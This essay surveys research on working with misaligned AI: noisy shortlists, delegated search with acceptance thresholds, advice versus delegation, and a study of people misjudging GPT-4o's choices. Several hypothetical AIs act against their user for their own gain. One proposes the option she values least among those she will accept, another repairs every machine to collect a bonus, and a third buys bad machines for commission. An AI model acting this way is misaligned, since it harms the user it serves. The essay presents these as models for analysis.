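*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Jiaxin Song, Parnian Shahkar, Kate Donahue and Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury, November 2025) studies an AI that shortlists options for a user who can misjudge them even when she has all the facts. The AI ranks m items and shows her the first k, as a navigation app shows two or three routes out of many. She can choose only from this shortlist, and she picks the item that looks best to her, which sometimes isn't the one that suits her best.

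The AI in this model follows a fixed ranking, with or without random errors, and doesn't anticipate what the user will pick, so it isn't strategic. The user makes the strategic choice beforehand, when she decides which AI to use.

### A model of noisy rankings

To describe the mistakes, Song and colleagues mostly use the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. The user has a true ranking of the items, but each time she chooses, she acts on a ranking drawn at random around the true one. An inversion is a pair of items that the drawn ranking puts in the wrong order. Each inversion multiplies the probability of a ranking by the same factor, q = e^(−φ), where φ is her accuracy. A ranking with d inversions therefore has probability

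q^d / Z,

where Z is the sum of q^d over all possible rankings. If q is 0 she never makes a mistake, and if q is 1 every ranking is equally likely.

Suppose she has three routes to an appointment. Route 1 gets her there on time and is worth 1 to her. Route 2 gets her there ten minutes late and route 3 an hour late. She would miss the appointment on both, so each is worth 0. Her true ranking is 1, 2, 3, and q is 1/2. The table lists every ranking she might act on and what she would then pick.

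| Ranking she acts on | Inversions | Weight | Pick from all three | Pick from {1, 2} | Pick from {1, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The weights add up to 2.625. Acting alone, she picks route 1 in the first two rows, so her chance of picking it is 1.5/2.625, or 0.571. An AI that makes no errors and ranks the routes as she does would show her routes 1 and 2. She would then also pick route 1 in the fifth row, which would raise her chance to 1.75/2.625, or 0.667. An AI with the ranking 1, 3, 2 would show her routes 1 and 3. She would then pick route 1 in the first three rows, so her chance would be 2/2.625, or 0.762.

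The misaligned shortlist is better because she rarely mistakes route 3 for the best one. In the Mallows model, the chance that she swaps two items depends only on how far apart they are in her true ranking. When q is 1/2, she swaps neighbouring items 33% of the time, but items nine places apart less than 1% of the time. With ten routes, she would find the best one 50% of the time alone, 67% of the time from a shortlist of the best two, and 99% of the time from a shortlist of the best and the worst.

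An AI that never makes mistakes could do better still by showing her only route 1. A shortlist of two makes more sense if the AI can also be wrong.

### When the AI makes mistakes too

Suppose the AI's ranking is as noisy as the user's, with the same q, and their errors are independent. An AI whose true ranking is 1, 2, 3 then shows routes 1 and 2 with probability 4/7, routes 1 and 3 with probability 2/7, and routes 2 and 3 with probability 1/7. The user finds route 1 with probability

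4/7 × 0.667 + 2/7 × 0.762 = 0.599.

If the AI's true ranking is 1, 3, 2, the first two probabilities swap places and she finds it with probability 0.626. The table gives the result for every possible AI ranking.

| AI's true ranking | User's chance of finding route 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.626 |
| 1, 2, 3 (aligned) | 0.599 |
| No AI | 0.571 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.531 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.490 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.313 |
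| 2, 3, 1 | 0.299 |

Four of the six AIs leave the user worse off than she would be alone, because she can't ignore a shortlist the way she could ignore advice.

Alone, the user and the aligned AI would each find route 1 only 57.1% of the time, but together they find it 59.9% of the time. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, had already proved that an equally accurate user and AI do better together when the AI shares her ranking and shows her two items. The gain depends on their making different mistakes. If the AI made the same mistakes as she does, it would always include the route she was going to pick, and her chance of finding route 1 would stay at 57.1%.

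Donahue and colleagues also show that the gain turns into a loss if the user anchors on the order of the AI's list. In the extreme case, she treats the AI's order as the true one and makes her own errors on top of it. The AI puts route 1 first with probability 4/7 and second with probability 2/7. She picks the first item on the list two thirds of the time, so she gets route 1 only 47.6% of the time. An AI with the ranking 1, 3, 2 gives her the same chance, so the advantage of misalignment disappears as well. Song and colleagues assume that she sees the shortlist as an unordered set, and acknowledge that this is almost certainly untrue in practice.

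### Which disagreements help

Suppose two AIs differ only in how they rank items i and j. The first ranks i above j, as the user does, and the second ranks j above i. Song and colleagues prove that the second AI makes the user less likely to end up with i and more likely to end up with any other item. The second AI shows j more often and i less often. Because the user values j less than i, she is less likely to choose it over the other items on the shortlist.

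Two results follow:

1. If i and j are both worthless to her, the swap helps. It takes probability away from a worthless item and gives some of it to items she values.
2. If i is her favourite, the swap hurts. It takes probability away from her best outcome and spreads it over worse ones.

These results hold for the Mallows model and for any other noise in which an extra inversion makes a ranking less likely and the names of the items make no difference. But the first result requires the lowest two items to be equally worthless. If they differ in value, the swap may hurt.

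When only one item has value, repeated swaps lead to the best possible AI, which ranks her favourite first and the rest in reverse order (1, m, m − 1, ..., 2). The worst AI ranks her favourite last and the rest in their original order (2, 3, ..., m, 1). If she has several equally good favourites and everything else is worthless, the best AI ranks all the favourites first and the rest in reverse order.

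In other cases there may be no general answer. Song and colleagues compare an AI that shares the user's ranking of ten items with one that reverses the bottom five. Both AIs, only one, or neither may help the user do better than acting alone, depending on how accurate the user and the AI are.

### How much the values and the user's accuracy matter

Suppose route 2 now has some value v because the appointment might start late. With routes 1 and 2 on the shortlist, the user expects 2/3 + v/3. With routes 1 and 3, she still expects 0.762. The misaligned shortlist is therefore better only if v is below 2/7, or about 0.29. For other levels of noise, the condition is

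v < (1 − q)/(1 + q + q²).

| q | Chance of route 1 alone | From {1, 2} | From {1, 3} | {1, 3} is better if v is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.983 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.369 | 0.526 | 0.544 | 0.04 |

A user who chooses almost at random is nearly as likely to pick route 3 as route 2. Replacing route 2 with route 3 therefore prevents few of her mistakes and makes each one worse. An accurate user rarely picks route 3, so the replacement helps her even if route 2 is worth quite a lot.

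Song and colleagues give general conditions for shortlists of two items. Under the Mallows model, reversing items i and j is certain to hurt her if

v₁ − vᵢ ≤ q^Δ/(1 − q^Δ) × (vᵢ − vⱼ),

where v₁ is the value of her favourite and Δ is the number of places between i and j in her ranking. (The published lemma ends with Δ instead of the difference in value, but its proof requires the version given here.) The condition holds if she is very inaccurate, or if i is worth nearly as much as her favourite and clearly more than j. It is sufficient but not necessary. In the route example with q at 1/2, it shows that the swap hurts once v reaches 0.5, although the swap already hurts above 0.29.

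A swap is certain to help if some other item is much more valuable than the two being swapped, the user is reasonably accurate, and the two items are clearly separated in her ranking. In one of the paper's examples, four items are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, and φ is 1. Both AIs show two of their top three items, usually the first two, and the misaligned AI swaps the second and third items. The paper's condition guarantees that the user gains from this swap if the first item is worth at least 32 times as much as the second. A direct calculation shows that about 1.7 times is enough, so misalignment can help in many cases that the general condition doesn't cover.

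### When mistakes depend on value

The Mallows model assumes that the user finds route 2 more tempting than route 3 even when both are worthless to her. That is plausible if arriving ten minutes late seems much like arriving on time, but not for every choice. Song and colleagues also consider the Plackett-Luce model, which is the same as quantal response when she chooses between two items. Her choice then depends only on the difference in value, and she picks an item worth d less than the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(d/β)), where β is the amount of noise. She is equally likely to pick either of two worthless items, so reversing their order changes nothing.

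Misalignment can still help in this model if the items differ in value. If the shortlist contains her favourite and one item worth d less, her expected loss from mistakes is

d/(1 + e^(d/β)).

The further an option falls below the user's favourite, the more she loses by mistakenly picking it, but the less likely she is to do so. Her expected loss is greatest when the gap d is about 1.28β, so the most harmful option to shortlist alongside her favourite is one that is noticeably worse but still easy to mistake for it.

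Suppose the routes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If β is 0.25, she expects 0.940 from routes 1 and 2 and 0.982 from the misaligned shortlist, routes 1 and 3, so the misaligned shortlist is better for her. If β is 1, she expects 0.811 and 0.731, so the misaligned shortlist is worse. Replacing the second item on a shortlist with a worse one always hurts her if the value of the replacement is within 1.27β of the value of her favourite.

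Song et al. also simulated both kinds of noise with four items and a shortlist of two. With Mallows noise, the fully aligned AI did best when the values fell moderately from one item to the next. When they fell steeply, every AI that ranked the user's favourite first but reordered the rest did better than the aligned one. With Plackett-Luce noise and values that fell very steeply, the AI's ranking of the lower items hardly mattered, because the user almost always found her favourite.

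### One AI for many users

An AI often has to offer the same shortlist to users who want different things. Song and colleagues consider two goals for such an AI. One is to maximise total welfare, the average of the users' expected payoffs weighted by how common each type of user is. The other is uplift, which means every type of user does better with the AI than alone.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose some users have the true ranking 1, 2, 3 and value only route 1, while others have the ranking 2, 1, 3 and value only route 2. Everyone's q is 1/2, and the AI shows two routes and makes no errors. If it shows routes 1 and 2, each user picks her favourite with probability 0.667, compared with 0.571 alone, so the AI achieves uplift. If it shows routes 1 and 3, the first group's chance rises to 0.762 because they can no longer pick route 2 by mistake, but the second group's falls to zero because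 their favourite is missing. Showing routes 1 and 3 gives the higher total welfare once the first group makes up more than 7/8 of users.

The conflict isn't always severe. In a simulation with six items and users who disagreed only about the top three, requiring uplift lowered the highest possible welfare by at most 0.035, from 0.989 to 0.954.

Uplift is easy to achieve if users value only their favourites, the shortlist has room for all of those favourites, and at least one item is nobody's favourite. The AI can show every item that is somebody's favourite and leave out the rest. Each user then has fewer distractions and can still choose her favourite.

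A single user is also certain to gain if the AI is as accurate as she is and agrees with her ranking of every item that has any value to her. The shortlist must contain at least two items and leave out at least one. The AI may rank the worthless items in any order.

### Why some randomness can help

The AI that maximises total welfare makes no random errors. A noisy AI shows different shortlists at different times, so the welfare it produces is an average over those shortlists. An AI that always showed the best of them would produce at least as much welfare.

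This assumes that the designer can choose the ranking. If the ranking is fixed and bad, noise can raise welfare. Suppose an AI always shows items 1 and 2, which only 1% of users value. The other 99% get nothing from it, but occasional errors would sometimes show them an item they want.

Randomness can also be necessary for uplift. In the paper's example, three types of user each value a different item, and the AI can show only two items. If it always shows the same two, at least one type never sees her favourite and gets nothing. If it instead ranks the three favourites first with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each appears on the shortlist at least 1/8 of the time. A user who sees her favourite picks it at least half the time, so every type succeeds with probability at least 1/16. If the users' own judgement is close to guesswork and there are many more than 16 items, all three types do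 better than they would alone.

Song and colleagues expect small amounts of noise to help minorities more than they harm everyone else. When an unusual item appears, the people who love it are likely to pick it, and most others can see that it isn't for them. The researchers suggest that this is a reason for generative AI tools to use a positive temperature, which makes their answers vary. They also suggest changing the temperature from one query to the next.

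### Why the best shortlist is hard to find

Finding the ranking that maximises total welfare is NP-hard, even if each user values only one item. The difficulty comes from users whose favourites are easy to confuse. The proof represents each user as a point in a network and joins two users if their favourites look alike to them. The best shortlist of k items would then serve k users, no two of whom are joined, and finding such a group is a well-known NP-hard problem.

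Deciding whether any ranking and noise level would achieve uplift is also NP-hard. But checking whether a particular AI achieves uplift is feasible when the shortlist is short, because there are few enough possible shortlists to go through them all.

These results concern the worst cases. Song and colleagues adapted a method from retail for deciding which products to stock, and used it to find the best ranking for 20 items and 720 types of user in under three minutes. However, their method requires the AI to know how common each type is. The model also assumes that all users are equally picky, meaning that a first choice is worth the same to every user, as is a second choice, and so on.

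### A test with sushi preferences

To see how the two goals compare for realistic preferences, Song and colleagues used a dataset in which about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They kept only five kinds and supposed that a restaurant could put three of them on its menu. All 120 possible rankings of the five kinds occurred, and only 2.5% of participants gave the most common one.

The dataset doesn't contain values or mistakes, so the researchers had to assume both. They gave each person's first choice a value of 4, her second a value of 3, and so on down to 0. They treated the rankings as people's true preferences and added simulated errors from the Mallows model. They then compared three menus: one that maximised total welfare, one that maximised the number of people who gained, and one taken from the most common ranking.

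At most levels of accuracy, the menu that maximised welfare made far fewer people better off than the other two menus. The menu from the most common ranking did fairly well on both welfare and the share of people who gained. Once people were accurate enough, further accuracy reduced the share who gained from each menu, because an accurate person needs less help and loses more if her favourite option is missing from the menu.

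The study shows how much the choice of goal can matter for a varied population. But nobody in it chose sushi from a menu, so it can't show whether real people confuse similar items often enough to benefit from a misaligned shortlist. It also can't separate differences in taste from mistakes people made when ranking the sushi.

### Is the better AI really misaligned?

The weak claim holds for some AIs in this model, because the user can do better with a shortlist than alone. The strong claim appears to hold too, since she chose route 1 with probability 0.762 from the misaligned AI's shortlist and 0.667 from the aligned AI's. But whether the strong claim holds depends on what counts as an aligned AI.

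Song and colleagues first describe an AI and a user as aligned if they agree on the value of every item, and later define misalignment as disagreement about how the items rank by value. If routes 2 and 3 are both worthless, an AI that ranks route 3 above route 2 can still agree with the user about every value and differ only on which useless route looks better. The winning AI in the first example could therefore be perfectly aligned under either definition.

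If route 2 is worth, say, 0.1, the user prefers it to route 3, so she really disagrees with the AI, which ranks route 3 higher. She still does better with this AI, because her expected value is 0.762 with its shortlist and 0.700 with the shortlist of the AI that shares her ranking.

However, each AI simply shows the first two items in its ranking, without considering how the user will choose between them. An AI that shared her objective and knew about her mistakes would calculate her expected result from each shortlist and show her routes 1 and 3 itself. Against this aligned-AI benchmark, the strong claim fails as it did for advice, because an aligned AI with the same information can copy any misaligned one. The user can gain from misalignment only if the aligned AI doesn't account for her errors.

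### What this means for training AIs on users' rankings

A developer who trains an AI to reproduce a user's ranking would get one that shows routes 1 and 2. If the AI were trained to improve the outcome of the user's choice, it would show routes 1 and 3 whenever route 2 is worth little enough. A tester who judged shortlists by how highly the user rates each item would score the second AI's lower. In the ten-route example, the best shortlist has two routes, and one of them is the worst of the ten.

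*Misaligned by Design* reports a related problem in training classifiers. Engineers often build the human's objective into training, for example by penalising some errors more heavily than others. The paper finds that it is sometimes better to ignore that objective during training and adjust the classifier's predictions afterwards. It explains this by treating the classifier as having two tasks, learning to tell cases apart and choosing how to label them. Building the objective into training gives the right incentive for choosing labels but can weaken the incentive to learn.

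Song and colleagues suggest that designers should perhaps personalise less when people are unsure of their own preferences, and that users might sometimes seek out less personalised tools. This goes further than their theorems support. With the noisy AIs above, only one of the five misaligned rankings beats the aligned one. A user who picked one of those five at random would find route 1 with probability 0.452, well below the 0.571 she gets alone. Less personalisation helps only if the AI still ranks her favourite first and misorders the right options below it.

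An AI that allowed for her mistakes would need to know more than her ranking. If the Mallows model is right, a developer could learn her ranking and her accuracy by watching her choose many times, but her choices would look the same whether route 2 was worth 0.1 or 0.9. The best shortlist differs between those cases, so the developer would also have to learn how satisfied she was with the routes she took.

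## An AI that searches and proposes, or decides outright

A shortlist gives the user a choice, but many AI agents return a single result. A coding agent may try twenty patches and submit one, and an AI travel agent may search hundreds of fares and propose one booking. The user can judge that result but can't see the options the AI rejected.

In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) ask how much a user loses by relying on an AI to search for her. In one of their examples, a regulator can approve or block a merger, but the companies design it. In their main model, the AI examines n options, each drawn independently from the same distribution. Option i is worth xᵢ to the user and yᵢ to the AI, and neither value is negative. The AI proposes one option, and the user sees its value to her and accepts or rejects it. Rejection is worth 0 to both.

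The user can't search for herself, so her acting-alone benchmark is 0. An aligned AI would always propose the option she values most. If x* is the value of that option, the aligned-AI benchmark is E[x*].

The user's only power is to announce in advance which proposals she will accept. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that announcing a suitable set of acceptable proposals can get her any result that she could get with a more elaborate procedure, such as asking the AI to report on several options.

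### What a threshold achieves

Suppose the AI finds two options, each with a value to the user that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI gets 1 − x from an option worth x to her, so their interests are opposed. But it prefers any accepted proposal to a rejection, which gives her some leverage.

If the user accepts everything, the AI proposes the worse option and she gets 1/3 on average. An aligned AI would give her 2/3. If she instead announces that she will reject anything worth less than θ, the AI proposes the worse of the options that pass.

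| Options that pass | Probability | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | θ² | 0 |
| One | 2θ(1 − θ) | (1 + θ)/2 |
| Both | (1 − θ)² | (1 + 2θ)/3 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding them up gives

1/3 + θ − θ² − θ³/3.

This is highest when 1 − 2θ − θ² = 0, so the best threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Her expected payoff is then about 0.552, which is 83% of what an aligned AI would give her. But 17% of the time neither option passes and she gets nothing.

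A threshold also helps if the AI doesn't care what the options are worth to her and picks at random among those that pass.

| AI | Payoff with no rule | Best threshold | Payoff with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers what she values less | 0.333 | 0.414 | 0.552 |
| Indifferent to her values | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.593 |
| Aligned | 0.667 | none needed | 0.667 |

With no rule, she loses 0.333 by having the hostile AI instead of the aligned one. Using the best threshold for each AI reduces this loss to about 0.114.

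The threshold works only if the AI believes she will stick to it. Once it has proposed an option worth 0.3, she would rather accept that than get nothing. If the AI expects her to give in, it will propose the worse option every time, and she is back to 0.333. She can commit by having a program enforce the threshold, as when a code repository automatically blocks any patch that fails its tests.

### The guarantee of one half

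To find the best threshold in the example, the user had to know what the AI wanted. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that she can guarantee herself half of E[x*] without knowing this. She sets θ so that the best option has an even chance of passing. (If there is a substantial chance that the best option is worth exactly θ, she must also decide whether such a proposal passes, and at least one of the two choices gives the guarantee.)

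The proof compares a ceiling on E[x*] with a floor on her payoff. Write (xᵢ − θ)⁺ for the amount by which option i exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. The best option can't be worth more than θ plus all these excesses together, so

E[x*] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺].

For the floor, at least one option passes half the time, and she then gets at least θ. This is worth θ/2 on average. She also gets the excess of whatever the AI proposes. If option i is the only one that passes, the AI has to propose it. The chance that none of the other options pass is at least 1/2, because half the time no option passes at all. The options are independent, so this chance is the same however good option i is. Option i therefore adds at least half its expected excess, and

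her payoff ≥ θ/2 + ½ Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺] ≥ ½ E[x*].

In the example with two options, this rule sets θ at about 0.707. The user gets 0.423, or 63% of the aligned-AI benchmark. The rule is stricter than necessary for this AI, but it guarantees her at least half the benchmark, whatever the AI wants.

The proof doesn't use the AI's payoffs, but the user needs to know the distribution of her own values and the number of options the AI examines. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the AI searched may matter more than knowing how much it gains from its proposal.

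### The gambler and the prophet

The proof comes from a different problem, in which a gambler sees n prizes one at a time and can keep only one. Any prize the gambler passes up is gone for good. A prophet who knows all the prizes in advance takes the best. A prophet inequality guarantees the gambler some fraction of what the prophet gets. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that the gambler gets at least half by taking the first prize above a single well-chosen threshold.

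The AI's search becomes the gambler's problem if the options are ordered from the AI's favourite to its least favourite. The AI proposes the first option that passes the user's threshold, and a gambler who saw the options in that order and used the same threshold would stop at the same one. An aligned AI corresponds to the prophet. Every guarantee for a gambler who uses a threshold is therefore also a guarantee for the user.

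This link gives better guarantees in special cases. If an option's value to the user is independent of its value to the AI, and both vary continuously, a single threshold guarantees 1 − 1/e of the benchmark, or about 63%.

If the user can also see how much the AI gains from its proposal, she can secure close to 74.5% when the AI examines many options. A gambler who is offered prizes one at a time should be choosy at the start and less so as the prizes run out. The AI's favourite options correspond to the first prizes, so the user should demand more from a proposal the more the AI gains from it.

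### When half is all she can get

In general, no rule for accepting proposals can guarantee the user more than half of what an aligned AI would give her. Suppose the AI always finds an ordinary option worth 1 to the user, and one time in 100 it also finds a rare one worth 100. The AI prefers the ordinary option. An aligned AI would give her 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 on average. If she accepts ordinary options, the AI always proposes one and she gets 1. If she accepts only rare ones, she gets 100 one time in 100, which also averages 1.

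The guarantee also requires that the value of one option reveal nothing about the value of another. (What a single option is worth to her and what it is worth to the AI can be linked, as they were when the AI got 1 − x.) Suppose instead that the quality of everything the AI finds depends on the state of the market:

| Market | Probability | Values of the options the AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1/2 | 2 |
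| Fair | 1/4 | 2, 4 |
| Good | 1/8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Excellent | 1/8 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |

An aligned AI would give her 5 on average. A hostile AI proposes the worst option that meets her threshold. A threshold of 2 always gets her 2, a threshold of 4 gets her 4 half the time, a threshold of 8 gets her 8 a quarter of the time, and a threshold of 16 gets her 16 an eighth of the time. Each threshold therefore gives her 2 on average, or 40% of what an aligned AI would give her. If the table continued in the same pattern to ten kinds of market, she would still get 2 on average, while an aligned AI would give her 11.

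Such links seem common. Fares on one route tend to rise and fall together, and a coding agent that has misunderstood a bug will probably write several bad patches. A user who could observe the state of the market herself could avoid the problem by setting a different threshold for each state.

### Searches that cost something

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also study a search in which both sides know the options but not which are available. Option i is available with probability pᵢ, and checking it costs cᵢ. The AI does the checking, but the cost reduces the user's payoff as well.

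Her threshold should then apply to xᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ instead of xᵢ. For example, suppose an AI is looking for a hotel room. One hotel is worth 10 to the user, has a room with probability 0.2, and costs 1 to check, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5. Another is worth 7, has a room with probability 0.5, and costs 0.5 to check, so it scores 7 − 1 = 6. With a threshold of 5.5, she would accept only the second hotel, and the AI would have no reason to check the first. A suitable threshold again guarantees her half of what she would get from the best possible search. If the AI can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

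In both versions, an AI that can find an acceptable option has a reason to look for one. Kleinberg and Kleinberg left open the case in which the AI draws new options one at a time, pays for each, and decides when to stop. This case may be the most realistic for an AI agent, because its provider pays for computing time.

### Letting the AI decide

A threshold is no use to someone who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. She can still ask the AI for advice or let it decide. The economist Wouter Dessein compared these choices in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

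The example with the worn parts illustrates his argument. The AI knows the share ω of parts that are worn and wants to replace ω + b. If it decides, it replaces that share, and the user's loss is b² in every state. (In the model, the AI can choose a share above 1, which here would mean ordering spare parts.) If it only advises her, it can't credibly report an exact number. With N intervals, one of the two terms in the cheap-talk loss is b²(N² − 1)/3, which alone is at least b² when N is at least 2. Delegation is therefore better than advice whenever the advice conveys any information.

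When b is 1/4 or more, advice is worthless and she loses 1/12 by deciding alone. Delegation is still better if b² is below 1/12 (b below about 0.289). Above that, she should keep the decision.

Dessein concludes that, in general, a principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. If she keeps control, she can correct for the AI's bias, but the AI responds by being vague, and she loses more from the missing information than she would have from the bias.

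She can do better still by limiting what the AI may choose. Bengt Holmström began the economic theory of delegation in the 1970s with the question of how much freedom to give an agent. Suppose the user lets the AI replace any share of the parts up to a cap c. Below the cap, the AI still overshoots by b. Above it, the AI replaces c, and her loss is (c − ω)². Her expected loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

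This is lowest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Loss with the best advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With the cap, the user does better than she would alone whenever the AI's bias b is below 1/2, which is twice the bias at which its advice becomes worthless. She still does no better than she would with an aligned AI.

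Delegation is better for the user here because cheap talk conveys information so poorly. If the AI could commit to a reporting rule, she would lose nothing by keeping the decision. With the language models Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested, a receiver who had learned to correct for a bias of 0.12 also lost less by relying on advice than she would have by delegating fully.

The comparison between advice and delegation also changes when there are only two options, because the AI can recommend the option it would have chosen. If following its recommendations is good for the user, she follows them and gets the same payoff as from delegation. Otherwise, she decides alone and does at least as well. When the repair AI's bonus is above 1, she gets 0.7 with advice but only 0.3 with delegation, because the AI repairs every machine.

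### Aligned enough for what?

A bias that is harmless in one decision can do harm in another. With a bonus of 0.5, the repair AI repairs only faulty machines, and the user can safely let it decide. But if she also lets it look after cheap appliances, where the right decision is worth only 0.3 instead of 1, it prefers to repair every appliance, because the bonus is worth more to it than being right.

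However small the bonus, some decision has lower stakes. Recent work in decision theory generalizes this to trusting an AI with any problem that might arise. Suppose that in some situation the AI would choose action A, but the user would choose B if she knew what the AI believed and wanted. Then there is a problem in which A and B have different results only in that situation, and delegating it can only hurt her. So she can be willing to delegate every problem only if she has no such disagreements with the AI.

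An AI that shares her goals can still fail to meet this condition if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose an AI with exactly her payoffs estimates a 60% probability of a fault when the evidence supports 95%. It will correctly choose a repair that is worthwhile above 50%, but will wrongly reject a more expensive one that is worthwhile only above 80%.

Trusting an AI in a single context requires much less. The AI only has to do better than the user would, on average over the decisions likely to come up there. Its knowledge, and any opportunities it has that she doesn't, can make up for its bias.

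For example, suppose the user can buy used machines and resell them. Each is equally likely to gain her 4 or lose her 6. Buying one would lose her 1 on average, so without help she buys nothing. An AI can tell good machines from bad ones 90% of the time. It shares her payoff but also gets a commission from the seller. When a machine looks good, its expected value to her is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3. When it looks bad, its expected value is −5. As long as the commission is below 5, the AI buys only machines that look good.

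One can compare the AI with the user by adding up, for each, the losses from buying bad machines and the gains missed by not buying good ones.

| Who decides | Losses on bad purchases | Gains missed | Total | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| AI with a commission of 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| AI with a commission of 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The AI with a commission of 1 is aligned enough for this job, but the AI with a commission of 6 isn't. In each row, the total is 2 minus her average payoff, so choosing the lower total gives her the higher average payoff.

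An AI may also face different decisions than she would, because it can do things she can't. In decision theory this is called the AI's reach. Suppose the AI with a commission of 6 can also bid at an auction closed to her, where every machine gains her 2. If half of its purchases come from there, she gets (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 on average, so even this AI is worth using. Reach can also hurt her. If every machine at the closed auction lost her 5 instead, the AI would still buy them, and she would lose 3 on average.

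When the AI and the user face different decisions, the totals in the table are no longer comparable, since one of them may have more to gain. It is simpler and safer to compare the user's average payoffs with and without delegation. One proposed alternative is to subtract the gains each achieves from their total errors, and to delegate if the AI's score is lower. This counts a missed gain twice, once as an error and once as a gain not achieved. For the ordinary machines, the AI with a commission of 6 scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the user scores 2 − 0 = 2, so she would delegate and lose 1 on average instead of breaking even.

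Any such comparison requires her to estimate the AI's accuracy, its bias and the decisions it will face. If the decisions are small and frequent, she can delegate some of them and compare the results. Trial and error may be too risky when decisions are rare and the stakes are high.

### Can a more biased AI be a better delegate?

If the AI's information is fixed, greater bias never makes it a better delegate. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) proves this for decisions with two options. The misaligned party there is a human expert, such as a social worker deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse, and the algorithm belongs to the principal. The same mathematics applies if the expert is an AI.

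The user and the AI each switch from one option to the other when their belief passes a threshold. Suppose 30% of machines are faulty and the repair AI can run a test that is right 80% of the time. The user wants a repair if the probability of a fault is above 0.5, and the AI, with a bonus of b, wants one if it is above (1 − b)/2. They disagree about whether to repair when the probability is between those two thresholds. Xu calls one AI more misaligned than another if the first AI's range of disagreement with the user contains the second's.

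The probability of a fault is 0.63 if the test indicates one and 0.10 if it doesn't. If the bonus b is below about 0.81, the AI repairs only when the test indicates a fault, as she would. Delegation then gives her 0.8, compared with 0.7 if she acts alone. With a larger bonus, the AI repairs whatever the test shows, and she gets 0.3. Increasing the bonus therefore never raises her payoff from delegation.

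The example also illustrates Xu's rule that the user gains from delegation only if the AI's evidence can lead it to different decisions and she would agree with each of them if she saw the evidence herself.

A better-informed AI can be a worse delegate. Suppose only 20% of machines are faulty and the bonus is 0.5, so the AI repairs a machine if the probability of a fault is above 0.25.

| Accuracy of the AI's test | Probability of a fault after a bad result | What the AI does | User's payoff from delegation |
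|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.23 | Never repairs | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.37 | Repairs after a bad result | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.69 | Repairs after a bad result | 0.9 |

At 70%, the test can change the AI's decision even though it is too unreliable to justify the change from the user's point of view. She can avoid the loss by deciding alone, which also gives her 0.8. Xu concludes that always requiring delegation can make some decisions worse.

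Xu's result on misalignment depends on the assumption that the AI has the same evidence whatever its bias. Bias then affects only how the AI uses that evidence, which can't help the user. In Che and Kartik's model, a difference of opinion helps because it makes the adviser search harder for evidence.

The same can happen with delegation. The repair AI that had to pay for its own inspections also needs a moderate bonus to make them worthwhile when it makes the decision itself. But the user still does no better than with a fully aligned AI, which would inspect without a bonus.

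### How people misjudge an AI's alignment

All these comparisons assume the user knows how the AI would decide. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people do. In January 2025, they recruited 300 people in the United States and gave them nine decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing with strangers and playing simple games. Participants earned tokens worth a tenth of a cent each for their choices.

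They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average when it made the same decisions for a busy human user. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o, although participants didn't know this. The table shows averages for five of the decisions.

| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
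|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 staked on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens out of 200 staked on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens out of 100 given to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was 4 to 12 times closer to what people chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. People seem to have expected the AI to behave like an average person. He et al. call this anthropomorphic projection.

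Participants also expected the AI to share their individual tastes. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a decision they had never faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. When He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices, these participants projected their own tastes to a similar extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

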